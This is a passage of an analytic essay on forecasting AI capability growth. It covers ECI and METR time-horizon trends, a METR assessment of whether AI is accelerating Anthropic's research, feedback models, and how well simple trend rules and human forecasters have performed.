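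The paper's other model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic ability and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves that start at regular intervals can look like continuous exponential growth until the last one flattens. On this view, the trend lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new sources of progress, much as Moore's law needed new generations of chips.

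This second model gives similar forecasts to METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off afterwards. METR's tasks cannot test that properly because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Other evidence goes against an early plateau. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued rapid improvement in the abilities most relevant to AI research, and the ECI was still rising at least as fast as in 2025. Progress may still level off, but the data up to 2025 did not reliably show when.

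### A trend break that few could have predicted

The change in 2024 was a trend break with a step too small to count as a jump. Epoch AI's two trend lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The step looks larger compared with the slow progress after GPT-4. At that pace, o1-mini's 6.6-point lead over the previous record equals about five years of progress, half of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump.

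The steeper slope soon mattered much more than the initial step. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above where the older line would have been. The step accounts for fewer than 5 of those points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

Nobody could have used the curve alone to predict the break. In the spring of 2024, the latest scores suggested that progress was slowing, and extrapolating the recent trend would have predicted a gain of a point or two over the next year. Instead, the record rose by about 17 points between April 2024 and March 2025.

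People who followed the causes of progress had a better chance of predicting the change in speed. The press had reported rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, and OpenAI's researchers knew before September 2024 that the method worked. When OpenAI released o1-preview that month, it published charts showing that scores rose steadily with more training and more thinking time. The charts gave outsiders a good reason to expect faster progress, at least in mathematics and programming. But they plotted scores against computing power, not dates, so forecasters still had to guess how quickly developers would scale up the method and how long they could continue.

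## The dispute over a further acceleration since late 2025

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up in late 2025, and METR estimates that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as before. People disagree about the cause. If Anthropic adopted a better training method, its rate of progress may have risen once and could stay at the new level. If AI systems are speeding up the research used to build their successors, each improvement will make the next one come sooner, and a forecast based on today's rate will be too low.

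### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

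Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

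Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

Outsiders can examine one part of the evidence, the scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

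The estimate also depends on which models are included, and is 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If total speed has doubled, progress without that contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI became the main factor later. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the causes. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured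 a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Whether the acceleration is twofold or slightly less matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

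### One speed-up at each company

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments. Looking at each company's best models separately, nostalgebraist attributes the industry's 2024 speedup to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when it suddenly sped up by about the same factor of two on both the public ECI and Anthropic's version. Each company's scores follow a roughly straight line before its speedup and a steeper one after.

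OpenAI's speed-up put it ahead of its rivals, so for a while its trend was nearly the same as the industry's. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective speed-ups and slightly faster after them, which allowed it to catch up. The frontier is not rising four times as fast as it did before 2024, as it would be if the industry had doubled its speed twice. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the later change may be the same one OpenAI went through, the start of large-scale reasoning training, arriving about a year later.

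A steady frontier can hide such a change, because it records only the leader's score. Suppose company A gains 14 points a year throughout. Company B starts level with A, gains 10 points in the first year and 20 points a year after that. B is 4 points behind at the end of the first year and needs another eight months to catch up. For those twenty months the frontier rises by 14 points a year. When B takes the lead, the frontier's rate increases to 20 points a year, eight months after B sped up.

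The frontier can speed up even if every company advances at its own constant rate. A follower can overtake the leader only by being faster, so each change of leader makes the frontier steeper. A forecaster who also plots the companies in second and third place can predict some of these changes. In the example, B's scores show the acceleration eight months before the frontier does.

nostalgebraist's account would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. OpenAI had already sped up during METR's earlier period, which raises the rate that later progress has to beat.

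The timing is a difficulty for this account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it must have waited until later that year to scale up its reasoning training. That is possible, but AI coding agents were also becoming much more useful in late 2025, and the date alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused the acceleration. METR and nostalgebraist have similar views of late 2025. They disagree mainly about what kept progress fast through 2026, and METR's reasons for attributing this to AI are redacted.

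### A jump from a larger model

Some of the acceleration may be a one-time jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family above its Opus models. It scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. Anthropic estimated how much its trend had steepened, using different dates for the start of the faster trend. If it started with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it started with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the slope rose by a factor of 4.28, but that estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

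Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that data from the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with progress equally fast before and after it. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's data also include unreleased models, dated from when most of Anthropic's employees could use them. The newest of these stayed on the steeper trend line, whereas a one-time jump alone would have left them below it. Adding them raised the estimated change of speed from about 1.7 to 1.9.

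However, a step combined with a smaller change of slope fits well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an Anthropic model to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. When the line followed the largest model family available at each date, first Opus and then Mythos, scores jumped at Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The factor was 1.69 when dprkay placed the change of slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it.

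The two descriptions are more similar than they appear from these numbers. dprkay's slopes after Mythos are 27 to 29 points a year, and the later trend on METR's graph is about 29. The descriptions differ mainly in how fast Anthropic was progressing beforehand, about 17 points a year in dprkay's fits and 15 in METR's. Extending either line gives nearly the same score a year from now. The choice between them matters for explaining the cause, because a larger model might bring a jump without any help from AI researchers.

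dprkay thinks that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old speed for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old speed. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is what feedback from AI research would produce. But dprkay also lists more ordinary possibilities, including growth in the number of researchers and plain noise in the scores.

### What other measures show

The public ECI gives only weak support for a second acceleration. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November 2026, beating the previous record of 169. A gain of 14 points a year from the score of 155 at the end of 2025 would have brought the frontier to 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about six months ahead of that pace. But this one release raised the frontier's average gain since the start of the year from 16 points a year to 22. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point".

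Google DeepMind's experience seems to count against a general effect. In October the company reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the effect is very recent or too small to change the index's trend.

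METR published new time-horizon results on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between METR's January estimates of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. If the speed had doubled again, the doubling time should have fallen to between 45 and 65 days. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rate of roughly 5 ECI points per time-horizon doubling at the index's launch. At that rate, a doubling every 3.6 months equals about 17 points a year, only slightly faster than the trend since 2024.

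This comparison is limited because METR changed its tasks and because a trend fitted over several years can hide a recent change. But an earlier check gave a similar result. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend for the 50% horizon and on or just below it for the 80% horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote METR's update, also tested work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing what to study and judging ideas are large parts of research, so an AI that excels at well-specified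 tasks may speed up research less than one would expect from its benchmark scores.

### Time horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that the usual measures greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. He compares the length of task that AI completes at an 80% success rate in this internal work to METR's 80% horizon, which he estimates from the same models' ECI scores. The estimated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

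Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

Naam's critics argue that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. The conversion assumes that the relation between ECI scores and horizons holds for models far beyond those used to establish it, and this could account for some of the gap. Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam has little data from Anthropic and criticises it for publishing less than OpenAI.

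Another objection is that some real tasks may be impossible, for instance because the request is unclear or the necessary files are missing. Suppose that a fraction u of tasks is impossible for any model. METR's curve then becomes

chance of success = (1 − u) / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h if every task is possible, a sixteenth of h if 15% are impossible, and zero if 20% are impossible. The 80% horizon is therefore extremely sensitive to a few impossible tasks, and it can make a model look weak even if the model is very good at the rest.

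This could explain why the internal horizons are so short, but not why they grow slowly. If the share of impossible tasks stays the same, the 80% horizon still grows in proportion to h. Growth would look slower if employees gave AI harder or vaguer work as it improved, which seems likely because people delegate harder jobs to a tool once it can do more. Four months is also a short test, since at METR's pace the horizon should have only slightly more than doubled in that time.

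Naam's figures are still a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon on METR's tasks as a week of independent work in a company. They are weaker evidence on whether progress has sped up, because an error in the horizon's estimated length need not affect its estimated growth rate.

### How AI research could feed back into its own speed

Until recently, the rate of AI progress depended mostly on people, money and chips, none of which changed much when a new model came out. If AI does a large part of the research, the rate also depends on how good the current models are. A simple version of this is

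dy/dt = r + ky,

where y is the number of points gained from today, r is today's rate and k measures how strongly each gain speeds up later progress. The gain after t years is (r/k)(e^(kt) − 1). The table uses an invented starting rate of 20 points a year.

| Increase in yearly rate for every 10 points gained | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 60 |
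| 2 points a year | 22 | 49 | 82 |
| 4 points a year | 25 | 61 | 116 |

The three curves are equally smooth. After one year they differ by less than 5 points, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's score, but after three years they differ by 56 points. Feedback also enlarges errors in measuring current capability. If today's best model is 5 points better than its measured score, a forecast without feedback will be 5 points too low at every date, while one with the strongest feedback in the table will be 17 points too low after three years.

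Nobody knows the value of k, partly because AI speeds up researchers much more than it speeds up research as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes through the steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability grows through training compute and better methods. If better methods normally provide a fraction s of the growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total rate requires methods to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. When s is between a half and two-thirds, this is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches Cotra's figure. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows as the square root of labour, so labour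 has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's guess to about 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them 12 times as fast. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, concludes from the same figure that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that the code was as good as before. In Cotra's model, doubling researchers' productivity would make total progress only about 1.2 times as fast if methods provide half the growth.

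Guesses about the strength of the feedback have varied widely. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* suggested that a six-month time horizon would probably let companies double the speed of their internal research. If METR is right about Anthropic, a comparable effect arrived when the horizon was about a week, some 25 times shorter. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would take about seventeen months to grow from a week to six months. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

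Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI adds research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort makes AI more capable. He thinks the assessment shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the view that compute already holds everything back, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still appear later. He has changed his mind only a little about the third stage. The loop may or may not be strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more compute, but he thinks fully automated research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it isn't.

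Money is another limit. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart in which the top tenth of researchers by usage each consumed at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes hard to afford. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

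### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different curves from here. If reasoning training reached Anthropic late, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line at the new rate until that training reaches its own limits. If Mythos brought only a single jump, their growth should return to the old rate. If feedback is the cause, the line should keep bending upwards. METR's unreleased models already make a jump alone unlikely, but it could easily take more than a year to distinguish a straight line from a gently steepening one.

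Comparing companies would be quicker. OpenAI has used large-scale reasoning training since 2024, so a second lasting acceleration in its ECI scores would be hard to attribute to late adoption of that method. Its pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, but this evidence is inconclusive because OpenAI may have been catching up after its earlier trouble with scaling.

Companies have more direct evidence. They could publish how much their methods improve efficiency at a fixed amount of compute, with separate figures for pretraining and reasoning training, as well as how many researchers they have and how much compute they use for experiments. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, most of the efficiency gains should come from it, whereas help from AI should speed up work wherever AI agents are useful. Davidson has called for companies to release data on algorithmic progress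 so that outsiders can judge whether the feedback from AI to AI research could sustain itself.

A company could also run an experiment in which it randomly assigns similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with a model from a year earlier, then compares how much each project improved training efficiency. This would measure AI's effect on research more directly than counting lines of code or asking people how fast they feel they are working. The projects would still have to last several months, because an AI that helps people finish more experiments in a week may not help them choose better ones.

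## How simple trend rules perform on AI measures

A forecaster who doesn't know why AI progress sped up can still extend the trend, but has to decide how much past data to use. Fitting a line to a long record averages out the noise in individual scores, but the forecast is slow to reflect a change in the rate of progress. If forecasters use only recent scores, they can pick up the change sooner but are more likely to mistake one lucky release for a trend.

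### Long and short windows

Suppose the frontier speeds up from 6 to 14 ECI points a year, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the scores in a window covering the last few years. If f is the fraction of the window that lies after the change, the new rate's weight in the fitted slope is

weight = 3f² − 2f³.

The new rate has little weight at first, and counts for only 16% of the slope when a quarter of the window lies after the change. The table compares this delay with the error from noise, assuming a new record every two months that typically lies 1.2 points off the trend.

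| Window | Typical error in slope from noise | Fitted slope 6 months after the change | Fitted slope 12 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 4 years | 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

The best window depends on what kind of surprises are common. If lasting shocks to the index have size K and the rate drifts with size q, as in the models described earlier, the average rate over the last m years estimates the current rate with an error variance of about K²/m + q²m/3. This is smallest when m = √3 × K/q. With K equal to 3, the best window is about 16 months if q is 4 and just over five years if q is 1. Short records are not enough to determine q, and so cannot be used to identify the best window.

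*SynForecast* (2026) tested the trade-off on artificial monthly series, each 12 years long. The researchers added a sudden, lasting jump to a copy of each series and compared forecasts of the last 18 months with and without it. A neural network that saw only the latest 18 readings lost almost no accuracy when the jump came before those readings, but forecast badly when it fell among them. An exponential smoothing method that used the whole history lost a little accuracy after any jump at least six months old. The loss was probably small because smoothing gives old data less weight without discarding them. The test changed only the level of each series, and a change of slope like the one in 2024 causes larger errors the further ahead the forecast extends.

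A forecaster could also use a long window and switch to a short one when an alarm detects a change of speed. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* quickly detects a doubling of speed in simulations, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If one period in five contained a real doubling, and the method always caught it, only 40% of the alarms would be correct. On real data, the 2024 change fell just short of the doubling needed to trigger an alarm.

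### What forecasting competitions found

Three simple rules cover most of what trend-followers do. One draws a straight line through all the data, another draws it through recent data only, and a third assumes that the current rate will fade. Forecasters call the third a damped trend. If progress now runs at r points a year and a fraction φ of that speed remains after each year, then

gain after h years = r × (1 − φ^h) / (−ln φ).

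With r = 14 and φ = 0.8, the index gains 31 points in three years, compared with 42 on a straight line, and its total gain never exceeds 63.

Damped trends have a good record in other fields. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, calls damped smoothing "very robust" and hard to beat. Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run competitions in which researchers forecast large collections of mostly business and economic series. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that simple methods did at least as well as complex ones in the first and third competitions. The winner of the third averaged a straight line with simple exponential smoothing, which predicts no further growth. The average rises half as fast as the line, so this method also damps the trend.

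In the fourth competition, which had 100,000 series, machine-learning methods that treated each series separately did worse than damped smoothing. The two best entries used machine learning to find patterns shared by many series. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) reports that the organisers' own smoothing model, which could damp its trend, ranked fourth for the accuracy of its error ranges.

These results are averages over thousands of series, many of which probably slowed down. People who forecast AI progress have only a few series to learn from, and the main ones have sped up.

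### Two hindcasts from Epoch AI's table

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores can be used to test the rules on the period that included the 2024 change and on the period after it. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of 3.0 points a year. Extending that line gives 136 for June 2026, but the record by then was 162.5. The frontier reached 136 in September 2024, 21 months earlier than on that line, and would not have reached 162.5 until 2035 at the same rate.

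The same calculation worked very well a year later. The frontier rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. Extending this line gives 162.4 for June 2026, which was almost exactly right. For 9 November 2026 it gives 168.6, close to the record of 169 that stood the day before. But Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on 9 November, and the line would not have reached that level until March 2027, so the forecast was more than four months late.

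The table below adds other versions of the rules. The damped trends assume that a fifth of the speed disappears each year.

| Forecast made | Rule | Starting rate | For June 2026 (actual 162.5) | For 9 November 2026 (actual 174) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Line since March 2023 | 3.0 | 136 | 137 |
| June 2024 | Line since February 2024 | 11.4 | 152 | 157 |
| June 2024 | Damped trend | 3.0 | 135 | 136 |
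| August 2025 | Line since March 2023 | 9.9 | 158 | 162 |
| August 2025 | Line since September 2024 | 14.8 | 162 | 169 |
| August 2025 | Damped trend | 14.8 | 161 | 166 |

In June 2024 the shortest window gave the best forecast, but a careful forecaster would have had little reason to trust it, because it relied on a gain of 3.5 points in under four months and the 90% range for the earlier model's score was 7 points wide. A longer record would also have helped. The rate of about 8 points a year that Epoch AI found for late 2021 to early 2024 gives a forecast of 146 for June 2026. The 15-month window did worst because the standstill after GPT-4 took up most of it.

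*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar hindcast from September 2024, which only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. It covered a shorter period and used models from before GPT-4.

The near-perfect forecast for June 2026 was partly luck. Two months after GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.3 points, and a line from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro would have given a forecast of 159. The forecast made in August 2025 also depends on o1-mini's score, which has a 90% range of 133 to 138. Varying the score within that range moves the forecast between 161 and 166. A line through all the record-setting models is less sensitive to any one score. Epoch AI fitted such a line to reasoning models up to June 2026, and it gave 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174. The actual score was at the very top of that range.

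Both hindcasts also use scores that weren't available at the time, since Epoch AI revises old scores as new results arrive. In November 2026, a new scoring method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Changes of this size could explain part of the November error but not the 26 points in the first hindcast.

Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated a rate equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year, with a 95% range of 11 to 16. The record rose at 15 points a year from GPT-5's release to June 2026, which is inside that range, but at 19 points a year from the same release to 9 November, which is outside it.

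### The same choice for the time horizon

METR's first report on the time horizon, in March 2025, gave forecasters both a seven-month doubling time since 2019 and a faster recent one, which METR put at three to five months according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The longest horizon METR had measured was 56 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nine months after that model's release, the long trend implied a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the recent trend implied between 3 hours 15 minutes and 7 hours 28 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours 49 minutes, which was within the recent trend's range even though that trend rested on very little data.

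By January 2026, a forecaster could assume that METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days (using data since 2019), 131 days (since 2023) or 89 days (since 2024). Extending each trend from METR's revised estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives horizons of 19, 36 and 90 hours for 20 November 2026, when METR published its next update. The choice of start year therefore changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold.

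According to Faisal's report on the update, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, or some 40 hours. The middle window came closest, but this is not a precise test because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and GPT-6 Astra was no longer the newest leading model.

Cotra faced this choice when she made her forecasts for 2026. She calculated that the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100. If 40 hours is right, then with six weeks of the year left her first median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her quick reaction to one surprising model was an overcorrection that left her guess at least 2.5 times too high.

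A new version of a test can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR measured with both its old and new tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast of an eightfold rise on the old scale would therefore become a twelvefold rise on the new one. Costa calculates that checking such a conversion to within 10% would take about 31 models measured with both sets of tasks.

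### Published tests on benchmarks

In an early test, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen modelled BIG-bench scores as a function of training compute instead of dates. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), his model predicted the combined score well but individual tasks poorly. Averaging over tasks removes much of the noise, as it does in the ECI.

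Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. They sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups and predicted each later group by fitting each method to all the groups before it. Two methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either an Elo rating, based on which of two answers users preferred, or a single number summarising several benchmarks. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

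| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the benchmark summary | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting general ability first improved forecasts that started from release dates. This supports the earlier advice to extrapolate an index instead of each score. But some of the test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones.

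They also published forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they predicted 87% for the best publicly known setups and 54% for models in a simple, untuned setup. Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 by then, so the 87% forecast was probably a few points too high. They had thought reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

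Their error ranges for dates were much wider than their errors on scores might suggest. They expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. When the target is far above current scores, a small uncertainty in the trend's slope leads to a large uncertainty in the date AI will reach it.

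Forecasts based on compute are becoming hard to test. Of the 62 models Costa looked at, only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the company-controlled models from 2026 in that sample had a compute estimate. Most forecasters therefore use release dates as a proxy for compute, research and everything else that changes over time, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves.

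### Similar slopes at different levels

In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher Joel Becker defends trend-following for fields with little data. He starts by assuming that AI improves at a similar rate in all kinds of work, though it is much better at some than others. He expects doubling times of three to seven months for writing quality, research taste and other skills that are hard to measure. He admits he doesn't believe this literally, and says people usually come to trust straight lines after seeing them predict better than their own guesses.

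If he is right, a single measurement in a new field is enough for a rough forecast. Suppose that AI can now do ten-minute tasks in a field and we want to know when it will do eight-hour ones. The task length has to double 5.6 times, which would take 17 months at one doubling every three months and 39 months at one every seven. Those estimates are almost two years apart, but without a growth rate from other fields, the forecaster could not extrapolate from a single measurement.

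The best evidence for the idea is METR's comparison of time horizons in different fields. METR found that the horizons differed greatly in length but followed similar exponential trends. For example, AI was much worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at programming, but its horizon grew at a similar rate in both. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

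Research taste, one of the skills on Becker's list, has since provided a harder test. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts judge which experiments are worth running. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards (95% range 1.7 to 5 months). The recent rate fits Becker's range, but the earlier rate was half as fast as the slow end of that range. Extending the earlier trend for ten months would have produced a forecast that was too low by a factor of six.

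The break also appears when the researchers plot the multiplier against the ECI instead of time. Taste therefore did not simply follow general capability, and even someone who knew the future ECI exactly would have missed the change. The comparison with Becker's range is loose because doubling the compute multiplier may not be as large an improvement as doubling the time horizon.

Epoch AI's WeirdML index is another exception, since it kept its old pace when programming and mathematics sped up. This would fit Becker's explanation that pretraining improves AI at almost everything, while later training improves the particular tasks that companies choose, which have mostly been in software and AI research. If so, slopes should be similar only to the extent that progress comes from pretraining, and a company can speed up one field by changing its priorities.

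Becker doubts that reinforcement learning caused a general acceleration in 2024. He thinks METR's tasks have become more like the ones companies train on, and that a more representative set would show slower progress. He also suggests that METR's harder tasks may favour AI, because some let it check its score repeatedly while it works. If he is right about the tasks, the steeper slope may be suitable for forecasting METR's measure but not progress in other fields. With about 20 effective data points, the break could also be partly luck.

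A slope may not carry over to harder tasks in the same field either. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation between task length and difficulty may not hold beyond today's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Even if models keep improving at the same pace, the horizon will rise sharply if difficulty levels off there, and will seem to stall if difficulty rises more steeply.

### How much a few episodes can prove

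One good forecast and one bad one at a lead time of a year or two give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 99% for how often the rule works. To show with 95% confidence that a rule works at least 80% of the time, a forecaster would need 14 successes in a row. If the forecast periods don't overlap, that takes 14 years for one-year forecasts and 42 years for three-year forecasts.

Making a new forecast every month adds more errors but little evidence. Every long forecast made in the spring and summer of 2024 missed the same change of speed, so a dozen of them amount to roughly one failure. Adding more measures helps less than it seems to, because the measures test the same models and often share tasks. In Costa's audit, 73% of the quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. By his calculation, the results were so concentrated that they were equivalent to fewer than two equally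 represented sources.

The forecasts that missed have mostly been too low, but that doesn't show that trend rules are biased, because these records contain only accelerations. Almost any rule based on the past will forecast too low during an acceleration and too high during a slowdown. The damped trend looks like a poor choice for the same reason, and it could easily become the best of the three rules if growth in computing power slows.

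A few episodes can still show that an error range is too narrow. The top of Epoch AI's 90% range for conventional models was only 139 in mid-December 2024, even though Epoch AI included data from two months later when fitting it. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 that month. The range doesn't account for the arrival of a new kind of model. A forecaster who wants to include that possibility has to widen the range by judgment, because the record is too short to show how often new kinds of model arrive.

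## How accurately people have forecast the speed of AI progress

Since 2021, several contests and surveys have asked people to forecast AI progress and later scored their answers. Unlike a trend rule, a person can allow for a new kind of model before it appears. Even so, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and many gave ranges that were too narrow. The most accurate forecasts of benchmark scores looked one year ahead and came from people who already expected fast progress.

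### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

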